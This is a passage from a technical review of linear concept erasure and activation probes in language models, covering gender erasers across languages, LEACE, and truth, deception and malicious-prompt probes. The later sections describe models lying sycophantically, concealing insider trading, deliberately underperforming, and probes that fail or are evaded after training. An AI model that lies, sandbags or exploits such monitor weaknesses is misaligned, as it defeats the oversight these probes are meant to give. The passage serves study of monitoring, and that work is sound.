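| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

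An eraser trained on another language has almost no effect. The same-language results are probably inflated, because the paper describes only one training set per language and the new classifiers seem to have learned from the same biographies as INLP. But when the best erasers in English BERT were tested on separate data from the same source, leakage was only about five points, so the shared training data can't explain most of the difference between same-language and cross-language results.

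Simple geometry can explain why a probe transfers between two languages when an eraser doesn't. Suppose the gender directions in French and English have a cosine similarity of c, and the noise is equal in all directions. A French probe applied to English biographies detects a fraction c of the gap between women and men. Projecting out the French direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap for a new probe to detect.

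Gonen and colleagues found that the first INLP classifiers in English and French had a cosine similarity of 0.777. At that similarity, the French classifier would keep 78% of the English gap when used as a probe, but erasing with it would still leave 63% of the gap. Leaving only a tenth would require a cosine similarity of 0.995. Erasure therefore requires a much closer match between the two languages than probing does.

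INLP removed 100 directions, but the later ones added little. The second pair of classifiers had a similarity of 0.597 and the third 0.453. The average absolute similarity over all pairs of the 100 English and 100 French classifiers was 0.037, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions.

Gonen and colleagues conclude that the languages share a few dominant gender directions and that each also has many of its own. The later classifiers seemed to learn something specific to their language, since their accuracy in that language diverged from their accuracy in the others. But, as in English BERT, the number of directions INLP finds is poor evidence of how many gender directions a language has. A more direct test would compare the difference between the women's and men's averages across languages.

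The French and English biographies are also not translations of one another. The French ones cover 19 occupations and the English ones 28, and about 71% of the French biographies are about men, compared with 54% of the English ones. Some of the failure may therefore come from the difference in content rather than in language.

### Combining several languages

INLP might transfer unusually badly for an eraser, because its directions depend on examples near the border between the classes. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tested SAL, which is similar to the covariance method from the comparison on English BERT.

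They measured an occupation classifier's gender gap, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. They didn't measure leakage. The next table averages their main results over three models (multilingual BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and three languages (English, German and French). The gaps before erasure ranged from 13.7 to 27.6 points.

| Data used to fit the eraser | Average reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
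| The test language | 2.6 points |
| One other language | 0.4 points |
| The other two languages, in sequence | 0.6 points |
| All three languages, pooled | 1.1 points |
| All three languages, in sequence | 2.4 points |

"In sequence" refers to the method that Shao and colleagues propose. It removes a direction estimated from several languages together, then estimates and removes further directions from each language separately. Pooling the data gives a single direction that is a compromise between the languages. For example, if two languages' directions have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.777, removing the direction halfway between them leaves a third of the gap in each language.

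The sequence does much better than pooling, but only when it includes the test language. Without that language, using two languages instead of one hardly helps. There are exceptions, such as German in multilingual BERT, where the English eraser reduced the gap by 4.5 points and the German one by only 0.3. This may be noise, since Gonen and colleagues had found too few German biographies to use.

Shao and colleagues report more encouraging transfer on other data, but it is hard to interpret. They collected questions and answers from the English, Russian and Portuguese versions of Stack Overflow, a programming site, and tried to erase whether the author had a high reputation. The classifier predicted whether a post was helpful. In multilingual BERT, applying the English and Russian erasers in sequence cut the Portuguese gap from 16.2 to 1.7 points, although using only one of them left it at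 16.2 on average. The English and Portuguese erasers cut the Russian gap only from 18.0 to 17.9, while a Russian eraser cut it to 2.9.

In the Portuguese test, the eraser narrowed the gap between the two groups of authors, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 58.6%. Upvotes determine both a post's helpfulness label and much of its author's reputation, so erasing information about reputation is likely to damage information about helpfulness too. A classifier that can no longer recognise helpful posts will make similar mistakes for both groups, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the eraser removed reputation specifically.

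On a third dataset, which consists of tweets, erasers fitted only on other languages reduced the gap in 11 of 18 comparisons and increased it in the other seven. Some test sets were tiny; the Portuguese one had at most about 200 tweets.

### Which sentence the model prefers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable cross-language result in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. They fitted erasers on Wikipedia text in one language and applied them to the last layer of multilingual BERT. They then tested the model on pairs of sentences that differed in how stereotyped they were about gender, race or religion, and measured the percentage of pairs in which it assigned the higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. Their bias score is the distance of this percentage from 50%.

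The best eraser, SentenceDebias, removes the main directions along which sentence representations change when someone swaps words such as "he" and "she". It lowered the bias score by an average of 13% across all language combinations, compared with 1% for INLP. When Reusens and colleagues fitted it in English, the score fell from 9.3 to 6.6 points in German and from 17.7 to 15.1 in Dutch, but rose from 6.1 to 7.8 in English.

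These changes are small for a test built from three samples of 40 sentence pairs, so they may be largely due to chance. The measure is also a weak test of erasure. Reusens and colleagues attribute several of the increases to overcompensation, where the model starts to prefer the less stereotyped sentence. Such a model still distinguishes between the groups, so preferences closer to 50% may mean that the eraser shifted them without removing the concept.

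### Singular and plural verbs

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses the model's own predictions, but measures how much information about a concept affects those predictions. Its simplest concept is whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "The kids", for example, a language model should give "walk" a higher probability than "walks".

To find the subspace, they took Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and recorded the activation from which the model predicts that verb. They labelled each activation as singular or plural and fitted LEACE, which gave one direction. They did the same for the gender of French adjectives.

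They then measured the mutual information between the activation and the number of the next verb, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An erasure ratio compares the information left outside the subspace with the original amount:

erasure ratio = 1 − (information left) / (information before).

A ratio of 1 means that none is left. They calculate this in two ways:

- **Correlational erasure** uses the remaining part of each activation as it naturally occurs. It counts anything there that predicts the verb's number, including other properties that merely correlate with it.
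- **Counterfactual erasure** combines the remaining part with the number components of other, randomly drawn activations, and averages the model's predictions. It counts only the information in the remaining part that still changes whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb.

In an invented example from the paper, "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Even if an eraser removes exactly the right direction, the rest of the activation still reveals which verb comes next, and therefore its number. The correlational ratio is then 0, while the counterfactual ratio is 1. The counterfactual ratio thus avoids the problem that correlated occupations cause in leakage tests for gender.

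The table gives the results for the grammatical concepts. The last column shows how much of the original information the model can get from the subspace alone, where 1 is again the best value.

| Concept | Model | Correlational erasure | Counterfactual erasure | Information inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, English | GPT-2 Large | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Verb number, English | Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
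| Adjective gender, French | Small French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Almost a quarter of the information about verb number that affects the model's predictions survives erasure. Part of the calculation uses activations from text that the model generated, so the eraser is also applied to text from a different source than the Wikipedia sentences it was fitted on. Guerner and colleagues don't measure the effect of this change separately. They suggest that the information may survive because LEACE found a direction that mixes number with correlated properties, or because the model represents number nonlinearly, but they can't tell which. Erasure did little damage to other information about the next word, at least for these grammatical concepts.

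### Fitting with and without a prompt

Guerner and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 again for the study's other concepts, which were opinions about a restaurant's food, service, noise and ambiance. The counterfactual ratio varied from 0.29 to 0.84 across aspects and models, and the correlational ratio was usually far lower. The counterfactual ratio averaged 0.64 over all models and concepts, including the grammatical concepts.

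They got this result only after changing the fitting data. At first, they fitted the projection to the activation at the end of each review, as an earlier study had done, but this projection erased poorly. They then added a short prompt such as "The food was" to the end of each review, chosen at random from five per aspect, and used the activation at the end of the prompt for both fitting and evaluation.

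This is a hint that a subspace can depend on where in a text the researcher collects the activations, even for the same review and concept. After "The food was", the model is about to produce an adjective that expresses the opinion. At the end of the review, it could continue with anything. But Guerner and colleagues mention the failure only in a footnote and give no figures. They also don't specify whether they evaluated the first projection with prompts. If they didn't, the problem may have been that the activations at the end of a review represent the opinion less clearly, rather than that the eraser failed to transfer.

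The final procedure fits and evaluates the eraser on the same kinds of prompts, so its results don't show how well the eraser would work if someone asked about the food differently. One could test this by fitting the eraser on four of the prompts and evaluating it on the fifth.

### Changing the model's choice

Guerner and colleagues also tested whether erasure changes the model's choice between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Removing the number direction lowered accuracy for plural verbs, the less common class. Erasing French gender did not significantly reduce accuracy, which fits its lower erasure ratio.

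They then replaced the number component instead of only removing it. To make the model choose a plural verb after a singular subject, they inserted components from sentences with plural verbs. In both English models, this nearly always produced the intended form, almost as often as the unmodified model had chosen the correct one. Successful steering therefore isn't evidence of complete erasure, because a direction can control a model's choice even when a lot of the concept survives outside it.

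The restaurant reviews allow a stricter test of behaviour. In a benchmark called CEBaB, people rewrote reviews to change the opinion of only one aspect. Guerner and colleagues compare how this edit changes a classifier's predicted star rating with how erasing the aspect from the activations changes it. They report the cosine distance between the two changes, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. For ratings on a five-point scale, the distance with LEACE was 0.77 for a classifier based on BERT and 1.00 for one based on GPT-2, so erasing an opinion in GPT-2 had an effect unrelated to that of changing it in the text. Replacing the concept's component, as in the verb experiment, lowered the distance to 0.58 for BERT but only to 0.99 for GPT-2.

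### Erasing part of speech from every layer

The erasers so far in this section each worked on a single layer. Concept scrubbing, the procedure in *LEACE*, fits and applies an eraser to the input of every layer in turn. *LEACE* used it to remove part of speech from LLaMA and from Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, and measured how well the edited models still predicted text.

For each family, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on another 4.2 million from the same corpus. An automatic tagger labelled the parts of speech. They used SAL as the comparison eraser. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from every layer, drawing new directions for each batch of text. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte. Each additional bit means the model assigns, on average, half as much probability to each byte of the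 actual text.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
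| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies, not context. Three of the four Pythia models do worse than this after LEACE. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic and the preceding words, so it should beat this predictor. The erasers must have damaged something else as well, or produced activations that the later layers couldn't process properly.

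SAL and LEACE give the same linear guarantee on their fitting data, but SAL raises the error much more. The error can therefore rise a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the table doesn't show how much of the increase under LEACE is also unrelated to it.

The random control rules out the explanation that removing any small set of directions would break the model, but it is a lenient comparison. Removing 17 random directions out of 4,096 from LLaMA 7B's activations removes on average only about 0.4% of their variance. The directions that distinguish nouns from verbs probably carry much more variance, including information about other concepts. A fairer control would remove directions with as much variance as those LEACE removes, or the directions for an unrelated property.

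A higher error also doesn't show that the removal was complete, because a new probe could still recover part of speech from the model's activations. The behavioural test therefore needs a leakage test beside it. The erasers were fitted and tested on tokens from the same corpus, so the results don't show whether they would work on an unfamiliar kind of text.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removed linguistic properties from BERT one layer at a time, checked whether erasure had also damaged other information. The researchers fine-tuned the model after erasure, and in most experiments it could predict words well again. This suggests that much of the other information needed for prediction had survived. The same check on the scrubbed Pythia models would help show whether they had lost that information or could just no longer use it.

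## Experiments that carry a probe to new datasets

Unlike the erasers, the gender probes in multilingual BERT carried over well to new languages. Researchers have tested probes for truth and deception on larger changes, such as from plain statements of fact to lies that please a user. On some of these datasets, the probes do no better than chance.

### Early truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The network was highly accurate on affirmative statements, the only kind in the dataset, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated ones. They concluded that it had learned a property that correlated with truth only in the training data. Marks and Tegmark then trained a linear probe on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic, and it generalised to other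 topics and new types of statement. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace this failure to two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

x ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The activations of true and false affirmative statements therefore differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and those of true and false negated statements by 2(t_G − t_P).

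Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements scores activations along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The gap is zero when the two vectors have the same length, and if t_P is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones.

To test this, Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors to LLaMA3-8B's activations on all topics but one. On the remaining topic, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They also used these directions to build a lie detector, fitted only on simple factual statements, which detected lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy. This was good evidence that truth probes could transfer widely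 if the fitting data were varied enough, but it did not show which other kinds of variation mattered.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a wider range of data. They began with five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
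| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | A correct judgement of whether an action is wrong |

The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. A language model wrote the statements, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical data are 4,000 short items from the ETHICS collection.

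They also built two datasets of lies. For **sycophantic lying**, they first asked the model science questions to get its own answers, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The honest examples have the same question and user, but the user suggests the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

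In **expectation-inverted lying**, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then counts as honest, because the user expects it, and a true statement counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues also used three existing benchmarks, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform, or lie while playing a role.

The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging the activations over the tokens of each response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new samples from its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another, with the definitional probe reaching 0.99 on empirical statements. Transfer to the benchmarks was more selective. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

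The good transfer among the five kinds of truth may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the model layer and probe type by how well probes transferred among these same datasets.

The inverted-lying dataset labels every true statement as a lie, so a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 there, while one that perfectly detected whether a statement met the user's expectation would score 1. The actual score of 0.55 is close to neither. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on the inverted data and tested it on the five kinds of truth, where it scored about 0.28. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising, because this probe had learned to give false statements the higher scores.

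### Poor transfer and general directions

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. So there was a direction that worked on all of them, though training on one dataset hadn't found it, and the failures don't mean that the model has no general truth direction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, each with noise of variance 1. The average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is (1, 3, 0) in dataset A and (1, 0, 3) in dataset B.

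| Direction of the probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in A: (1, 3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Average of the two differences: (1, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shared number only: (1, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe trained on A relies mostly on a number that carries no information in B. Joint training on both datasets fixes this, but it would succeed even if they had nothing in common. For example, if the differences were (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), their average would still give an AUROC of 0.93 on both datasets, but that probe would be at chance on a third dataset where truth depended on a fourth number.

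We can't tell from the joint probe's success whether the model has one general representation of truth or several that a probe can add together. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones. Training the joint probe without one dataset at a time, and testing it on the one left out, would better indicate how well it detects new kinds of deception. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss these.

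They found more specific directions by using INLP in stages. They first removed the directions that worked on all datasets or on large groups of them, and then trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. They therefore describe a "spectrum" of directions, where some are general, some work for a few kinds of truth and others work for only one.

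Ying and colleagues' experiment with LEACE adds to the evidence that erasers transfer less well than probes. After they erased one kind of truth, new probes for that kind performed at chance, but new probes for the other kinds did about as well as before. This was true even of kinds similar enough for a single probe to work on both.

### Similarity between probes

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity that would explain the pattern of transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

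similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

The 98% is less remarkable than it sounds because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is high when the transferred probe gives nearly the same scores as a probe trained on the new data. Users also can't predict failure in advance with the formula, because fitting the second probe requires labels for the new data. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a low cosine similarity as evidence that a model represents truth differently in two datasets.

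### Base models and chat models

Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical detected sycophantic lying better in base Llama models, which are trained only to predict text, than in chat models, which are trained further to act as assistants. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

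Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good for Llama, but in two pairs of Qwen models the change appeared only when they penalised large weights more heavily. The link to behaviour is more speculative, since they didn't test whether moving the representation back would reduce sycophancy. Even the 0.74 found in the base models would be poor for a monitor.

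### When two labels always agree

The probe trained on inverted lying learned from data in which "honest" and "false" were the same label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that ordinary truth probes can have a similar problem. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The last two columns give the scores of two idealised probes.

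| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe that reads the bit | Probe that reads the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher has only examples in which the model should be truthful, she fits the probe to the two ally rows, where the bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe for one is then the same computation as training a probe for the other, so she cannot tell which of the two the probe reads, however many ally examples she adds. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

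On the rival rows, the probe that reads the bit has an AUROC of 1 for truth, and the one that reads the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0. For any probe, the two AUROCs on rival trials satisfy

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the bit,

because swapping the labels reverses every pair. A truth probe that scores 0.1 on deceptive text is therefore also a good detector of the prescribed answer, at 0.9. Its low score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

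This is the extreme case of the correlation between gender and occupation in the biographies. When the correlation is 0.8, a researcher can give more weight to the biographies that break the pattern, but when it is 1, no biographies break it.

### Tests of the aliasing argument

Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials with probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels differ. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed at random on each trial, so a probe couldn't work just by detecting which letter the model was about to write. The table gives final-layer AUROCs for the secret bit on rival trials that weren't used for fitting.

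| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (average of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
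| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

For the first five models, the ally-fitted probe's ranking was as bad as possible, yet the bit was still perfectly readable from the same activations. The last two models received reward training but learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. For them, the ally-fitted probe mostly read the bit correctly, so aliasing doesn't guarantee a reversal.

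The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival ones. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit remains readable, not that separating the labels accounts for all of the improvement. Anyone monitoring a model they haven't yet caught lying would have no labelled rival examples.

The choice of layer matters too. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe worked well up to layer 16 of 42 and reversed only in the later layers, so a monitor on a middle layer would have done well in this game. But the researcher couldn't have found out which layers were safe by testing on ally trials, because both candidate labels predict the same success there.

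The biggest limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model must compare two quantities to work out the bit. For Gemma with instructions to lie, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could detect a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. However, the model answered allies correctly only about three quarters of the time. Three attempts to train models with rewards to play this version also failed, so the clearest reversals all come from the game in which the prompt states the bit.

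### Hypotheses that failed

One hypothesis was that the reversal depends on whether a model learned to lie from rewards or from instructions. Results from Llama-3.1-8B in a plainer version of the game, without letters, seemed to support this: the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 with instructions. But the instructed model played worse, lying to only 73.5% of rivals. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both versions played perfectly, and the probe scored 0.000 in every case.

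How often a model lies doesn't predict the reversal either. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival, but the probe still scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it had barely learned to treat the two groups differently. A model's confidence in its answers didn't predict the reversal either. The probe reversed on every recorded model that was truthful to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals. Jayabahu reports this as a pattern in one game, not a general rule.

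A separate experiment shows that refitting a probe can make a model appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about rivals. Fitting a new ally probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording and kept unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. A researcher who looked only at the new probes might have concluded that some wordings reversed how the model represents truth.

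### Was the model lying, or told to lie?

Many deception probes use a different design. The researcher gives the model an honest or a dishonest instruction and trains the probe to tell which it was. According to Jayabahu's account, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new deception scenarios with probes of this kind. But "the instruction was dishonest" and "the model lied" are different labels. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree in a share

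γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

of the cases where the dishonest instruction asks for a lie. Each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. A fully obedient model gives γ = 1, and the data can't separate the labels. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one, so γ is about 0.785.

In Jayabahu's game, probes of this kind didn't rank actual lies consistently. With two wordings left out of the fitting data, the AUROCs for whether the model had obeyed the dishonest instruction were 0.607 and 0.080. This is a reason to test whether a probe detects lies among responses to the same instruction, though it doesn't contradict the strong results on other scenarios.

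von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran tests of this type on eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception. The team includes Bürger. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. They then put both answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this second arrangement.

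Whether this is a failure depends partly on what the probe is meant to detect. When a model plays a flat-earther, its answer agrees with the character's beliefs, and one could argue that a probe should follow those. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the normal assistant's beliefs, because a false answer can mislead a user regardless of why the model gave it.

Three further tests don't depend on this choice as much. Each reverses the usual link between truth and another property:

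- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so that the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **A character's belief:** The prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, without telling the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** The model must answer in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

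All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The problem that Jayabahu demonstrates in a game therefore seems to affect published probes too, though their fitting data may contain strong correlations rather than labels that agree in every example.

### Models that learned to deceive in training

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 models that had instructions or incentives to lie. All four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The activation probes got much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning text, still did well. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82. The comparison favours this detector,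 because Cooney had also used the reasoning text to verify what the models believed.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, deception probes performed worse outside the domain they were fitted on. Jayabahu cites their result as a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models. The training had not rewarded the models for evading a probe. Probes fitted within the domain still worked, so the activations still carried information about deception.

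The 0.376 is only weak evidence of aliasing, even though it is below chance. Its standard deviation is 0.261. If that is the spread across the four models, the standard error is about 0.13, and the mean is only about one standard error below 0.5. Some of the models may have scored above chance. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused this result, and notes that Taufeeque and colleagues have evidence that the model's representations changed during training.

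### Probes for malicious prompts

The same kind of failure occurs for a concept unrelated to lying. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machine probes on the last token's final-layer activation to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new samples from the same datasets.

They then tested probes on three new datasets. The probes had been trained on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from another dataset. One of the new datasets contains only harmless prompts and the other two only malicious ones, so the results are easiest to read as the share of prompts each probe flagged. The table covers the largest model from each family.

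| Model | Malicious training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTails | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
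| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Several of these probes flagged harmless prompts more often than malicious ones, so at the threshold used they did worse than flagging prompts at random. A change in the overall level of the scores could make a probe miss malicious prompts, and a new threshold might then fix it, but such a change is unlikely to explain why harmless prompts were flagged more often. The paper reports no AUROCs for these tests, so it is unclear how well the probes still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones.

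To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first showed that a classifier using only counts of words and short phrases was also accurate on the original datasets, usually above 95%. This shows that surface cues were enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes used them.

A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping its structure, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o also changed their instructional form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of prompts in the malicious datasets.

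The probes had also learned to react to particular words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the questions in a set of harmless ones with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

The rates for the bread-type questions may exaggerate the effect, because each question closely copies a malicious prompt and some of those prompts may have been in the training data. On Dolly's ordinary harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 21%. Still, changing the classifier didn't help. Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network in one model, and these also labelled only 23% to 30% of the innocent versions correctly. Changing the layer or using a base model made little difference to accuracy on AdvBench.

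The models could identify harmful prompts when asked directly. Three of them classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in every dataset tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench. That doesn't prove that a linear probe could have read the same classification from the activations, because a model computes something different when it is asked to classify a prompt than when it is about to answer it.

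## Trials of more durable erasure

Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the ways an eraser can fail. Some reduce estimation error, some deal with a second property that correlates with the concept, and others remove information that linear erasers leave behind. Nearly all trials of these fixes used new samples from the same source as the fitting data, so they are weak evidence of how well an eraser would work on a different dataset.

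### Reducing estimation error

Fitting the eraser on more examples should reduce estimation error. By the residual formula (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), doubling the number of examples, n, halves the squared difference remaining between the class averages on new samples. A simulation by He and colleagues is consistent with this. They predicted how much AUROC a linear classifier for another task would lose after LEACE, assuming complete erasure on new samples. With 625 examples per dimension, the prediction was off by 0.003 on average. With about 31 per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, and correcting for the part of the concept that survived erasure removed almost all of the error.

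Removing more dimensions is inefficient when the concept has only two values. Estimation error spreads the remaining difference over about d − 1 directions, so halving the squared difference by removing random directions would mean removing about 384 of BERT's 768. By the same approximation, fitting a second eraser on n new examples and applying it after the first would also halve the squared difference, but so would fitting a single eraser on all 2n examples. Removing extra dimensions helps more when the set of classes is open-ended, as with the speakers in HuBERT, although there it also removed information about speech sounds.

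Regularising the covariance estimate pulls the noisy sample covariance towards a simpler matrix. For two classes, this changes how much LEACE subtracts from each activation, but not the direction it subtracts along. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, regularisation should keep LEACE from memorising the labels, which may reduce the damage to other information. But an unregularised linear probe retrained afterwards would recover just as much of the concept as it would after ordinary LEACE.

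If the activations to be cleaned are a fixed collection, such as one a hospital shares with other researchers, the eraser can be fitted on that same collection. The linear guarantee then holds exactly for those activations. When He and colleagues did this with the chest X-rays, nonlinear probes still detected a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.771 when the eraser was fitted on other patients. An eraser that has to work on future text can't be fitted this way.

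### Keeping what the task needs

More data can't help when the concept correlates with something else, because LEACE then correctly estimates a direction that is partly about occupation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser called SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE) that protects a chosen task. It multiplies the activations by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

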